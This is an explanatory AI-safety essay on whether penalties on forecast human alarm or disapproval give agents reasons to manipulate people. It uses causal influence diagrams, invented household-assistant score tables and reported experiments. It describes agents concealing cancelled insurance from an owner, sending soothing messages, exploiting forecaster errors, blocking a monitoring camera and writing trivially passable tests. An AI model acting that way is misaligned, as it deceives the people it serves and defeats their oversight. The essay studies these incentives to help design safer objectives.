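# Do penalties on predicted human mental states give agents reasons to manipulate those states?

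## What does it mean to penalize a predicted mental state?

A penalty on a predicted mental state is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score according to what a person will probably believe, want or feel as a result of its actions. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant that manages the household's bills to cut monthly spending. Before the assistant settles on a plan, a predictive model estimates how alarmed the homeowner will be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the assistant loses points in proportion. Cancelling a forgotten streaming subscription loses it very few points. Cancelling the home insurance would save much more money, but the predicted alarm is high enough that the lost points outweigh the saving, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule to stop the assistant from cancelling it.

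Decision theorists call these points utility. Each outcome has a number, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected number. An agent can have utility in this sense whether or not it enjoys anything.

### The penalty formula

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave a general form for an objective with a penalty in it:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task value (such as money saved), R is the penalty term, and μ sets how much the penalty matters relative to the task. R was originally an impact measure, meaning it measured how far the AI had changed the world as a whole, but it could instead measure forecast human alarm.

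Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound, and they want performance close to that bound to be fairly easy to reach. Otherwise the AI could accept a huge penalty in exchange for an even bigger gain on the task. They put no bound on R, but an alarm scale has a maximum, so the designer of the household assistant has to match the ranges of u and alarm by hand. If u cannot exceed 10, alarm stops at 10 and μ is 1, then the most alarming plan scores at most 0, no better than doing nothing. Without the cap on u, a large enough saving would outweigh even the maximum alarm.

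R's value comes from a forecast of the owner's mental state, which can differ from the state the owner ends up in. If the model outputs 8, the assistant loses eight points even if the owner later doesn't mind. The forecast also depends on everything else in the plan, because the plan can change what the owner will be like and what they will know by then. Much of the trouble with these penalties comes from this dependence.

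R could track mental states other than an emotion like alarm. A designer worried about misinformation might penalize the number of false beliefs that a chatbot's users will probably form. With recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, people more often worry about preferences, so R might measure how far the user's tastes or politics will drift. R can also track disapproval, meaning how likely the person is to rate the agent's work badly. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) mention heavy penalties on influence as one possible way to remove a system's incentive to influence people harmfully.

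### Why designers want such a term

Listing every harm an AI should avoid is hard because the list has no obvious end. An AI designed to cure a woman's cancer could meet that goal by killing her and destroying every cell in her body, so the designer adds a clause against killing. As Armstrong and Levinstein describe, a more powerful AI can affect more of the world, so the designer must also rule out imprisoning people, then making them less happy, then reducing their free will or even their sense of having it.

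A person's reaction sums up many of these items at once. Most people would be alarmed to learn that an AI had killed, imprisoned or robbed someone, so a designer with a model that predicts alarm well doesn't need to write a separate clause for each. Predicted alarm also covers harms the designer didn't think of, as long as the person would recognize them. But people react only to what they notice and understand, and they are sometimes alarmed by harmless things.

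A similar idea came up on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. In the article *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for agents that avoid large side effects in general over agents that have learned which particular effects are bad. A commenter called Yudkowsky's version of the second option a straw alternative and wrote that, more realistically, an agent could leave a variable alone whenever it predicts that a human, if asked, would say "changing that variable is problematic". The surviving copy of the thread has no names, but the commenter is almost certainly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who makes the same case under his own name beneath Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016). The person who replies mentions editing the article, which suggests that this was Yudkowsky.

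Under Christiano's proposal, designers don't have to list every prohibition, only give the agent enough information to predict human judgments. An agent that predicts badly may suspect that people would object to many changes, but it could still behave correctly if it is suitably cautious about them. Christiano also argued that such an agent need not do worse than one with a hand-built impact measure. Suppose the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner will predict at least as well as a rule that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important, and it can use its predictions to avoid or flag big changes.

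Yudkowsky replied that the worry had always been that the process of teaching the agent what to avoid would fail, and had never been about an explicit list. One objection was that people can check only so much. Ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day get through 440 items, so if the agent flags a catastrophic act but ranks it 1,000th by probability of catastrophe, nobody looks at it. The other objection was that a predictor trained on labeled examples may generalize in some peculiar way that shows only when the agent gains new options. Christiano considered a similar change, in which a weak agent with dumb plans gives way to a smarter one that may use some of its cleverness to be "apparently low impact".

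Christiano and Yudkowsky had a related argument at the end of 2015 about replacing a human's answers with predictions of them. Christiano claimed that if an AI works well while it consults a person, a version that only predicts the person's replies will also avoid catastrophe, unless a prediction is wrong or the original would have failed anyway. Yudkowsky (2015) mostly agreed, provided that "good enough" prediction means accurate prediction, which is a stronger requirement than being reasonable given past data. He gave the example of ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The human finds this mistake absurd, but no sensible modeler with the AI's data would have predicted anything else.

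Errors of this kind do not average out in a penalty term. The agent searches for plans with high task value and low predicted alarm, so more often than chance it will choose plans whose alarm the model underestimates. Yudkowsky's caution seems right on this point, though it also counts against hand-built impact measures, since an agent can search for their loopholes in the same way.

Even if the predictor never errs, what a person would say if asked still depends on the person, and the agent may be able to influence the person first. Yudkowsky agreed in 2015 only on the condition that the predictive version introduce no new cases of "operator maximization", in which the system chooses its outputs to get a particular response from its operator.

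### Three ways to lower the penalty

The household assistant can lower the forecast in three ways. The first is better conduct, which means choosing a plan that gives the owner less to be alarmed about. The second is concealment, which keeps the owner from learning of the alarming part. The third is belief-shaping, which covers any act done to change a mental state, and here means making the owner less alarmed by the same news. A false report combines concealment and belief-shaping. The table gives invented scores for five plans, with μ set to 1.

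| Plan | Task value u | Forecast alarm R | U = u − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel two unused streaming services | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Drop the home insurance and tell the owner | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Drop it and leave it out of the monthly summary | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Drop it after a month of messages about how rarely houses burn | 8 | 3 | 5 |

If the assistant could choose only among the first three plans, the penalty would make it cancel the streaming services, as the designer hoped, instead of dropping the insurance. But the last two plans both leave the house uninsured and still score higher than canceling the streaming services.

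Increasing μ does not fix the design in this example, because no value makes cancelling the streaming services the best plan. Below 4.5, the assistant scores highest by leaving the insurance cancellation out of the summary. Above 4.5, it scores highest by doing nothing. Any μ large enough to make concealment score worse than cancelling the streaming services also makes both plans score worse than doing nothing. Other numbers would give other results. For instance, if the owner were sure to find out about the insurance, concealment would reduce the penalty very little.

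Yudkowsky gives a more extreme case, in which someone asks a powerful AI to paint every car pink while changing as little else as possible. People noticing that their cars are pink would itself be a change, and the AI could prevent it by subtly altering their brains. The penalty in this example applies to changes of every kind, but it still gives the AI a reason to interfere with minds, because changes in people's minds count too.

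An agent might also alter the predictor so that it outputs zero whatever the owner feels. This is reward tampering, in which a system modifies the process that produces its reward and neglects the task. In belief-shaping, the agent changes the owner instead, and the predictor remains intact and accurate.

### What counts as manipulation

An assistant can change someone's beliefs honestly. If it finds a cheaper insurance policy with the same cover and explains the terms, the owner's alarm falls because they now believe something true. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes to separate it from this kind of influence.

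- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases the reward, or reduces the loss, that the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** A system intends a behavior if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. This is a claim about how the system selects its actions, and it carries no view about consciousness or moral status.
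- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** On one account that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Deciding which shifts in belief or preference leave people worse off is a value judgment, and often a political one.

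In the strict sense, an agent manipulates someone when it has an incentive to shape their beliefs and does so intentionally, covertly and harmfully. Accounts differ on which of these four features they require. Some researchers drop harm and count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that many useful systems exist to influence people. For example, a program that orders math exercises so that students learn faster has an incentive to change the students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

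Covertness is the main feature that distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. When someone knows about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if the person meaningfully assents and coercion if they don't. Manipulation does not require falsehood. A person who wants to keep a friend off a plane can do it by mentioning real, recent crashes. The messages about how rarely houses burn could work in the same way, even if every statistic in them were correct.

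An incentive differs from both an intention and an effect. The household assistant has an incentive to calm its owner once the designer adds a penalty on forecast alarm to R, assuming that calming messages work and take little effort. The causal test for such a control incentive is whether influencing the owner's mental state is a means to higher utility. The assistant may never act on this incentive, because it has had too little data or training, lacks the capacity, or has settled during training on a tolerable strategy that doesn't involve the owner's mind. A language model can also manipulate someone without an incentive to do so, because it imitates manipulative writing in its training data.

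A system that tries actions at random while it learns might happen to tell a soothing falsehood once. The incentive and the effect are both present, but Carroll and colleagues think a definition that called this manipulation would be too lax. They suggest checking whether the system adapts. If the reassuring messages stopped working and the system switched to others that did, planning would be the natural explanation.

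Incentives still deserve most of a designer's attention. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant portion of the manipulative behavior that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. The designer can change those incentives before the system acts.

### Penalized disapproval and rewarded approval

A penalty may sound more cautious than a reward, as if an agent that loses points for upsetting people had less reason to work on them than one that gains points for pleasing them. In the simplest case the two are the same objective. Let D be forecast disapproval on a scale from 0 to 1, and let approval be A = 1 − D. Then

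U = u − μD = u − μ(1 − A) = u + μA − μ

The final μ is the same for every plan, so it cannot affect which plan ranks highest. An agent would therefore do the same things to avoid disapproval under the first objective as to win approval under the second.

Penalizing disapproval is equivalent to rewarding approval only under two conditions. First, approval and disapproval must be opposite ends of one scale. If the designer penalizes only active displeasure and scores indifference as zero, the agent has a reason to go unnoticed, whereas an agent rewarded only for active approval has a reason to show off. Second, the total difference between the two scores must not depend on what the agent does. If the agent is scored every day and can affect how many days the arrangement lasts, the penalty gives it a reason to finish early, while the reward gives it a reason to continue.

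Where the conditions hold, what researchers know about rewarding human approval applies directly to penalties. Yudkowsky describes an AI that learns what a strawberry is from a person in a control room, who presses a button whenever a strawberry appears. "Strawberries" and "events that make this person press the button" fit the training examples equally well. An AI that learned the second goal might study the person's psychology to get button presses without strawberries.

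Developers already train chatbots on predictions of human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues think that, without constraints on behavior, systems trained this way probably have an incentive to win raters' approval by any means, including manipulation. For example, they write, language models often sound authoritative even when they are wrong, possibly because this tone fools raters into approving incorrect answers.

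## When is changing the mind cheaper than changing the conduct?

An agent gains by changing a person's mind only if the change affects the agent's utility. A causal diagram can show whether a path for that effect exists. Calming a person and behaving better both use up some of the task value, so whether the agent takes that path depends on how much each uses up.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Each variable is a point, called a node, and an arrow from A to B means A directly affects B. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities, and circles for everything else. Arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision instead marks something the agent knows when it decides.

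People traditionally used influence diagrams to make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to work out what a machine learning system will tend to do given its objective. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies them to getting an AI system to report what it knows.

In the household example, the decision is the assistant's plan. Suppose at first that the designer measures the owner's alarm after the fact and subtracts it from the task value. Several routes then lead from the plan to the utility:

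- plan → money saved → utility
- plan → state of the insurance → news that reaches the owner → alarm → utility
- plan → owner's attitude to risk → alarm → utility

The designer added the penalty so that the assistant would keep alarm low by keeping the house insured. Belief-shaping lowers alarm by changing the owner's attitude instead. Concealment requires an additional arrow directly from the plan to the news.

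The picture contains no numbers, so a full model also needs a rule for every node except the decision. Each rule computes the node's value from chance and from the nodes with arrows into it. The agent supplies the rule for the decision, called its policy, which assigns a plan to each situation the agent might observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. With the full model, one can also work out what would happen if a node had a different value, by setting that value and recomputing everything that depends on it.

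### The control-incentive theorem

Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive with a what-if question of this kind. An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes before it decides, and X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. The left side is the expected utility when X takes the value X_d while the agent's actual decision affects everything else as usual. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence over X matters to its utility.

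If the insurer writes to the owner, the assistant cannot conceal the cancellation. Using the earlier insurance scores, its best plan is then to send the month of messages, which gives a utility of 8 − 3 = 5. Without the messages, the alarm would have been 8, and changing only the alarm to that level would reduce the utility to 8 − 8 = 0. Since 0 differs from 5, the assistant has a control incentive over the owner's alarm.

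In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the choice made with the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has a control incentive over X.

Value of control, an older concept, depends only on whether an agent would gain from being able to set a variable at will. A man deciding whether to water his lawn would gain from controlling the weather, but he has no control incentive over it, because using his sprinkler doesn't change the weather. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* about a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it cannot cause it.

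Everitt, Carey and their co-authors proved that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive over X if and only if a directed path, which follows every arrow forwards, runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

The proof has to show that the incentive is impossible without a path from the decision through X to the utility, and possible with one. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing it with its value under another decision changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not change the utility. In any diagram that has the full path, we can let the decision be 0 or 1, let each node on the path copy the node before it, and let the utility equal the last copy. The agent then does best by choosing 1, for a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under 0, the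 utility would drop to 0, so the incentive is present.

Here, "admits" means that some set of rules for the diagram produces the incentive, though the actual rules may not. For example, an owner who ignores every message can have the same diagram as an owner who believes every message. A path therefore shows only that the incentive is possible, although a missing path rules it out. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that nobody has yet established how often incentives arise when the diagram allows them, and that the diagram does not show how strong they are.

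A penalty can itself give a system a reason to control a user's opinions. Carey considers a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. The designer adds a penalty for the distance between the user's opinions and the opinions they would have held after seeing inert posts. In the causal diagram, this adds an arrow from the user's opinions to the system's utility, so the system gains by controlling those opinions, if only to keep them from changing. The penalty would create this incentive even if clicks did not depend on opinions.

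The theorem also does not distinguish good ways of exercising control from bad ones. The agent can affect the owner's alarm through the insurance or through the owner's attitude. If the designer removed the arrow from alarm to utility, the agent would no longer gain from sending soothing messages, but it would also no longer gain from keeping the house insured. Path-specific objectives are meant to block one route and leave the other open by crediting the agent only for effects that do not pass through a chosen variable.

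### Four kinds of forecast

Treating alarm as measured was a simplification, because the penalties at issue use a forecast of the person's mental state. How that forecast affects the agent depends on what the predictor takes into account.

| Forecast | What the predictor uses | What the agent can do to lower it | Effect on the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the plan | The owner's present state and the whole plan, including any messages | Behave better, conceal, or calm the owner | Steers conduct, but can also reward belief-shaping |
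| Made in advance | Only facts from before the agent chooses | Nothing | None, because every plan loses the same amount |
| Updated from evidence | Signs of alarm that appear while the agent works, such as complaints | All of the above, or tamper with the evidence | Steers conduct, but can also reward belief-shaping and tampering |
| Fixed-person | The owner as they were before the agent acted, and a full description of what it did | Behave better | Meant to steer conduct without rewarding belief-shaping |

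If the forecast is made before the assistant chooses a plan, the assistant cannot affect it, so the penalty gives the assistant no reason to manipulate the owner, but also no reason to behave well. Suppose the predictor examines the owner and outputs 4. Every plan then loses 4μ, the ranking of the plans stays the same, and the assistant cancels the insurance just as it would have without a penalty. The forecast is fixed for only one decision, however. If the predictor makes a new forecast each month from the owner's current mood, this month's messages can lower next month's forecast.

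When the predictor updates its forecast from evidence, the agent can manipulate the evidence instead of the owner. The household assistant could delete complaints before the predictor reads them, or send a satisfaction survey on the day a refund arrives. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version in which an agent moves blocks on a grid monitored by a camera. The agent was supposed to score with one block, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize total reward, taught it to obstruct the camera's view and then score twice.

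A predictor that forecasts the owner's alarm from the plan does so before the owner feels anything, so no causal arrow runs from the later alarm to the assistant's utility. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore implies that the assistant has a control incentive over the forecast but none over the alarm. But Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy. An accurate forecast is a very good proxy for alarm, since any message that would really calm the owner also lowers the forecast.

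Carey describes a similar case, which he credits to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a program that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The future state of the world lies on a path to the program's utility if one models it as maximizing reward, but is only a side effect if one models it as maximizing the estimate. The program and its behavior are the same in both models, so any harm it does to the future state may be just as finely tuned to its objective under the second model as under the first. When the predictor is accurate, it therefore makes sense to analyze a penalty on a forecast given the plan as if it fell on the alarm itself.

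### A worked example

Suppose the household assistant also looks after the owner's savings. The safe plan, worth 6 points, is to move them to an account that pays more interest. The risky plan, worth 10, is to lend them out through an online platform. The predictor now rates alarm from 0 to 1, and it forecasts 0.1 for the safe plan and 0.8 for the risky one. Before carrying out either plan, the assistant can spend a week sending the owner cheerful articles about investing, which subtracts 1 point from the plan's value and lowers the forecasts to 0.05 and 0.2.

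| Plan | Task value u | Forecast alarm R | U at μ = 1 | U at μ = 10 | U at μ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe with reassurance | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Risky | 10 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 2 | −14 |
| Risky with reassurance | 9 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 7 | 3 |

If reassurance were impossible, a large enough penalty would make the assistant choose the safe plan. The safe plan would score higher than the risky one whenever 6 − 0.1μ > 10 − 0.8μ, which is true for any μ above about 5.7. At μ = 10, the safe plan would score 5 points and the risky plan 2.

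With reassurance available, the agent lends out the money and scores 7. No weight μ makes the safe plan alone the best option, because the risky plan with reassurance beats it whenever μ is below 30, and the safe plan with reassurance beats it whenever μ is above 20. The risky plan alone scores highest up to a μ of about 1.7, the risky plan with reassurance from there to about 26.7, and the safe plan with reassurance above that. If doing nothing scores 0, it becomes the best option once μ passes 100.

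This result depends on how many points the assistant gives up for each unit of forecast alarm it removes. Switching from the risky plan to the safe one loses 4 points and cuts the forecast by 0.7, or about 5.7 points per unit. Reassuring the owner about the risky plan loses 1 point and cuts the forecast by 0.6, or about 1.7 points per unit. The assistant therefore starts using reassurance at a much lower μ. Reassurance then removes most of the penalty that would have made the safe plan attractive. Switching to the safe plan still loses 4 points but cuts the forecast by only another 0.15, or about 26.7 points per unit.

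In general, adding belief-shaping to a plan pays when

μ × (fall in the forecast) > cost of the belief-shaping

For the risky plan this means 0.6μ > 1, and for the safe plan it means 0.05μ > 1. Reassurance therefore improves the risky plan's score once μ exceeds about 1.7, but improves the safe plan's score only once μ exceeds 20, because the risky plan has more alarm to remove. Raising μ increases the gain from reassurance for both plans. The rule only shows whether adding reassurance improves a given plan, so the agent may still prefer a different plan. At μ = 40, for example, reassurance raises the risky plan's score from −22 to 1, but the safe plan with reassurance scores 3.

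One can also check whether the assistant sends the articles in order to calm the owner. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intended effects. An agent intended an effect if, were that effect guaranteed whatever the agent did, some other action would become at least as good as the one it took. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

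If the forecast were guaranteed to be 0.2 for every plan at μ = 10, lending out the money without the articles would score 10 − 2 = 8, which beats 7, so the assistant would stop sending them. By this test, it intended to lower the forecast, which with an accurate predictor means it intended to calm the owner. Ward and colleagues proved that intention requires the same kind of path as a control incentive. They also tried a behavioral version of the test on GPT-4, a language model, after telling it to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple".

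The reassurance in the savings example could be honest. For instance, the assistant might tell the owner about a government guarantee that covers the loans, which the owner didn't know about. If no guarantee exists and the articles merely put the owner in an optimistic mood, the assistant is exploiting that mood to get them to accept a dangerous plan. The score is 9 − 2 = 7 in both cases.

### When reassurance stops paying

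An objective can reward helping and manipulating equally. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user prefers either comedy or drama, and watches any video that matches this preference or is addictive. The recommender scores 1 whenever the user watches, so it can score 1 every time either by matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive videos. Even a small difference in how hard the two strategies are would decide which one it uses.

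In the savings example, the safe plan alone can score highest if reassurance lowers the score by more. If the articles lower the score by 2 points instead of 1, the safe plan alone scores highest for any μ between 20 and 40. At μ = 30 it scores 3, against 2.5 for the safe plan with reassurance and 2 for the risky plan with reassurance. Such a range exists whenever reassurance lowers the score by more than about 1.33 points. If it lowers the score by more than about 3.43, the risky plan with reassurance never scores highest, and the safe plan starts to score highest at a μ of about 5.7, just as it would if reassurance were impossible.

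Reassurance can also be too weak to change which plan wins. Suppose the articles still take 1 point off a plan's score, but only cut the forecast for the risky plan from 0.8 to 0.7 and do nothing for the safe plan. They would then raise the risky plan's score only if μ were above 10. At μ = 10, the safe plan already scores 5 points to the risky plan's 2, and a higher μ widens the gap.

Even then, the assistant has a control incentive over alarm in the formal sense. It chooses the safe plan because that plan keeps alarm low, and at μ = 10 an alarm of 0.8 would reduce its utility from 5 to −2. But it no longer gains from shaping beliefs. A designer therefore can't learn from the theorem whether a penalty is dangerous, and needs at least a rough idea of how much effort reassurance takes and how well it works. The effort required is unlikely to deter manipulation much, since an AI system can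 write messages very easily.

### Why forecasts reward early action

A penalty on observed alarm comes after the harm. Suppose the assistant lends out the savings in January and the owner finds out in February. An assistant that counts only its January score will lend out the money without reassuring the owner, because it earns 10 points and no penalty that month.

With a forecast, the owner's predicted alarm in February lowers the assistant's score in January. Designers want this because it can stop a bad plan before anyone gets hurt. But it also means that reassurance raises the score as soon as the assistant includes it in the plan. At μ = 10, the assistant that counts only January now scores 7 for lending out the money with reassurance and 5 for the safe plan. Calming the owner in March would not raise its score, because the forecast is about their reaction in February.

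An agent that also counts later scores can do more to prepare for them. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Training rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back.

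Farquhar and colleagues explain this with control incentives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Their alternative, MONA, rewards each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent then has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later ones, so it gains nothing by making a later evaluation easier. In the programming experiment, MONA produced a lower measured reward but better results on the held-back tests.

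However, the overseer's estimate is itself a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of that estimate, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The assistant that counts only January is in the same position.

Whether early preparation is worthwhile can also depend on what the agent will do later. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit lock that opens at 9-9. Choosing the second digit carefully helps an agent that has entered 9, but an agent that has entered 8 can no longer open the lock. In the savings example at μ = 10, a week of reassuring articles loses the assistant 1 point. It prevents a loss of 6 points if the assistant goes on to lend out the money, but only half a point if it chooses the savings account. An unexplained week of reassurance is therefore some evidence that an alarming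 plan will follow.

### Errors in the forecaster

An agent can also exploit a learned forecaster's mistakes to lower the forecast without changing the owner's mind. Suppose the forecaster has learned from old emails that owners who read the words "fully diversified" rarely complain. The assistant loses 0.2 points by putting these words in the notice about the loans, but the forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.1, even though the owner would be as alarmed as before. At μ = 10, this plan scores 9.8 − 1 = 8.8, more than the 7 points for actually reassuring the owner.

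The designer can notice this kind of error because the owner gets upset after a low forecast. Retraining the predictor on such cases would lower the plan's score to 9.8 − 8 = 1.8, and the assistant would go back to sending cheerful articles for 7 points. A more accurate predictor removes the reward for fooling it, but not the reward for changing the owner's state of mind.

Retraining can introduce new errors. Everitt and colleagues warn that a model of a user's clicks may incorporate the changes that earlier posts have made to the user's opinions. Similarly, a forecaster trained on owners who have already read weeks of soothing articles may predict calm as the normal reaction to risky loans. These owners don't complain, so their reactions match the forecast and the designer sees no error to correct.

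## Which baseline should changes in belief be measured from?

Soothing articles can shift what a forecaster treats as a normal reaction, so a designer needs an independent estimate of what the owner would think and feel without the assistant's influence. The household examples have so far measured alarm from zero, which means the assistant loses points for all the alarm its owner will feel, even alarm about a newspaper story it had no part in. Opinions have no natural zero. A designer who wants an assistant to leave its owner's politics alone has to penalize the distance between the owner's future views and some reference point, which researchers call a baseline.

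Most research on baselines concerns physical side effects, such as broken vases. Much of it applies to beliefs too, because a change in what someone believes is also a change in the world.

### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world given that the AI was switched on (X) with the world given that it wasn't (¬X). To give ¬X some probability, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI estimates how likely various facts are in each case, and the penalty R grows with the difference between the estimates.

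In one version, the designer describes each possible world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Then

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a complete set of values and the maximum runs over all such sets. The list covers beliefs without mentioning them. Share prices depend on what traders believe, so an AI that changed enough minds would probably change the closing numbers too.

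If people knew the AI was running, they might behave differently even before it did anything. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see it is active. Any visible impact then comes from the AI's decisions, which the penalty is meant to restrain.

People learn that the AI is active once it does something noticeable. A designer might set the penalty weight μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein object that a very small reduction in μ may take the AI from idle to dangerous, and that there may be no setting at which it is both useful and safe. News that an AI had done anything could spread and affect economic policy, philosophy or later AI development, in which case every useful act would have a high impact. An AI that could suppress the news would reduce the penalty R while still performing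 the useful act.

Another version of the penalty makes this incentive more direct because it defines impact as detectability. For example, a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace that anyone could find today probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner that receives a growing random sample of facts about a later time, perhaps 50 years on. They measure impact by the share of the facts the reasoner needs before the evidence favors "the AI was on" or "the AI was off" by more than ten to one. A smaller share means a larger impact, so the penalty must rise as the share falls.

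This measure rewards restraint, because an AI that reorganizes the world leaves traces everywhere. But memories and emails are traces too, so the measure can also reward concealment. If the household assistant cancels the insurance and the owner never finds out, the world contains less evidence of the assistant than if it had done so openly.

Any coherent message from the box would also reveal that the AI had run. Armstrong and Levinstein consider adding something that answers when the AI is off, such as a chatbot or a person. The AI then gets the lowest penalty by perfectly imitating whatever would otherwise have answered, even if that means repeating a chatbot's false claims about medicine.

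Armstrong and Levinstein describe two ways to get more out of such an AI. In one, the designer exempts the AI's message from the penalty R by comparing only worlds in which the same message came out. The message's effects on readers then occur in both worlds and add nothing to R, so the AI could mislead people in writing without being penalized for it. They therefore call this an unsafe output channel.

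The designer can instead exempt one result from the penalty. Suppose people will announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. The AI then has to keep the world close to one in which a random tip made them equally rich. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that telling the AI to bring about the announcement would be very dangerous, because what people announce is only loosely connected to what they want.

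They also set aside effects that are hard to predict. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, and the choice between apricots and biscuits decides a close election. They don't count this as high impact, since many small things could have swung the vote. Daniel Filan, in *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, is less sure, because an AI that is allowed to settle many close calls could strongly influence important features of the world. His worry seems especially relevant to opinions, since undecided people are often the easiest to influence.

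### Three baselines in one example

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the design of a penalty into two choices. One is the baseline, and the other is how to measure the distance from it. They compared three baselines:

- **Starting state.** The world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction.** The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. Armstrong and Levinstein's ¬X is a baseline of this type.
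- **Stepwise inaction.** The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

An invented example shows how the baselines differ for beliefs. The owner rates how badly they overpay for electricity at 2 out of 10, and newspaper stories will raise this rating to 5 by the summer. The assistant can earn 6 points by switching to a cheaper supplier, but the owner has to sign the contract, and seeing the new price raises the rating by another 3.

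The assistant can also shape beliefs in two ways. Hiding the newspaper stories loses 2 points and removes their effect on the rating. Falsely telling the owner that the new price is a one-off bargain loses 1 point and removes the effect of the contract.

The assistant loses one point for each point of distance from the baseline. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, it loses points only once, for the distance at the end of the summer, while with the stepwise baseline it loses points for each change when it makes that change.

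| Plan | Task value u | Final rating | U, starting state (2) | U, inaction (5) | U, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide the stories | −2 | 2 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Switch | 6 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Switch and hide the stories | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Switch and lie about the price | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Switch, hide the stories and lie | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −6 |

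The designer wants the assistant to switch suppliers and leave the owner's beliefs alone. Only the stepwise baseline makes this the best plan.

### Starting state: frozen opinions

With the starting-state baseline, the assistant does best by keeping the owner at 2, whatever the newspapers print. Even if it couldn't switch suppliers, it would score higher by hiding the stories than by doing nothing. Because the penalty also counts changes the agent did not cause, the agent has a reason to prevent them, which researchers call interference.

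Krakovna and colleagues produced interference in a gridworld, a simulated grid that an agent moves through one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt.

Scores ranged from 0 for undesired behavior to 1 for desired behavior. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and a distance measure called relative reachability, the agent scored 0, because it took the sushi away. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, agents scored close to 1.

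Relative reachability measures the fraction of possible states of the world that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach from the present state. If there are ten possible states, and the agent could reach eight from the baseline but only six of those eight now, the penalty is 2/10. In the full version, a state also counts for less if it takes longer to reach. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer bring about any state with sushi in it, so the penalty goes up even though the agent did nothing wrong.

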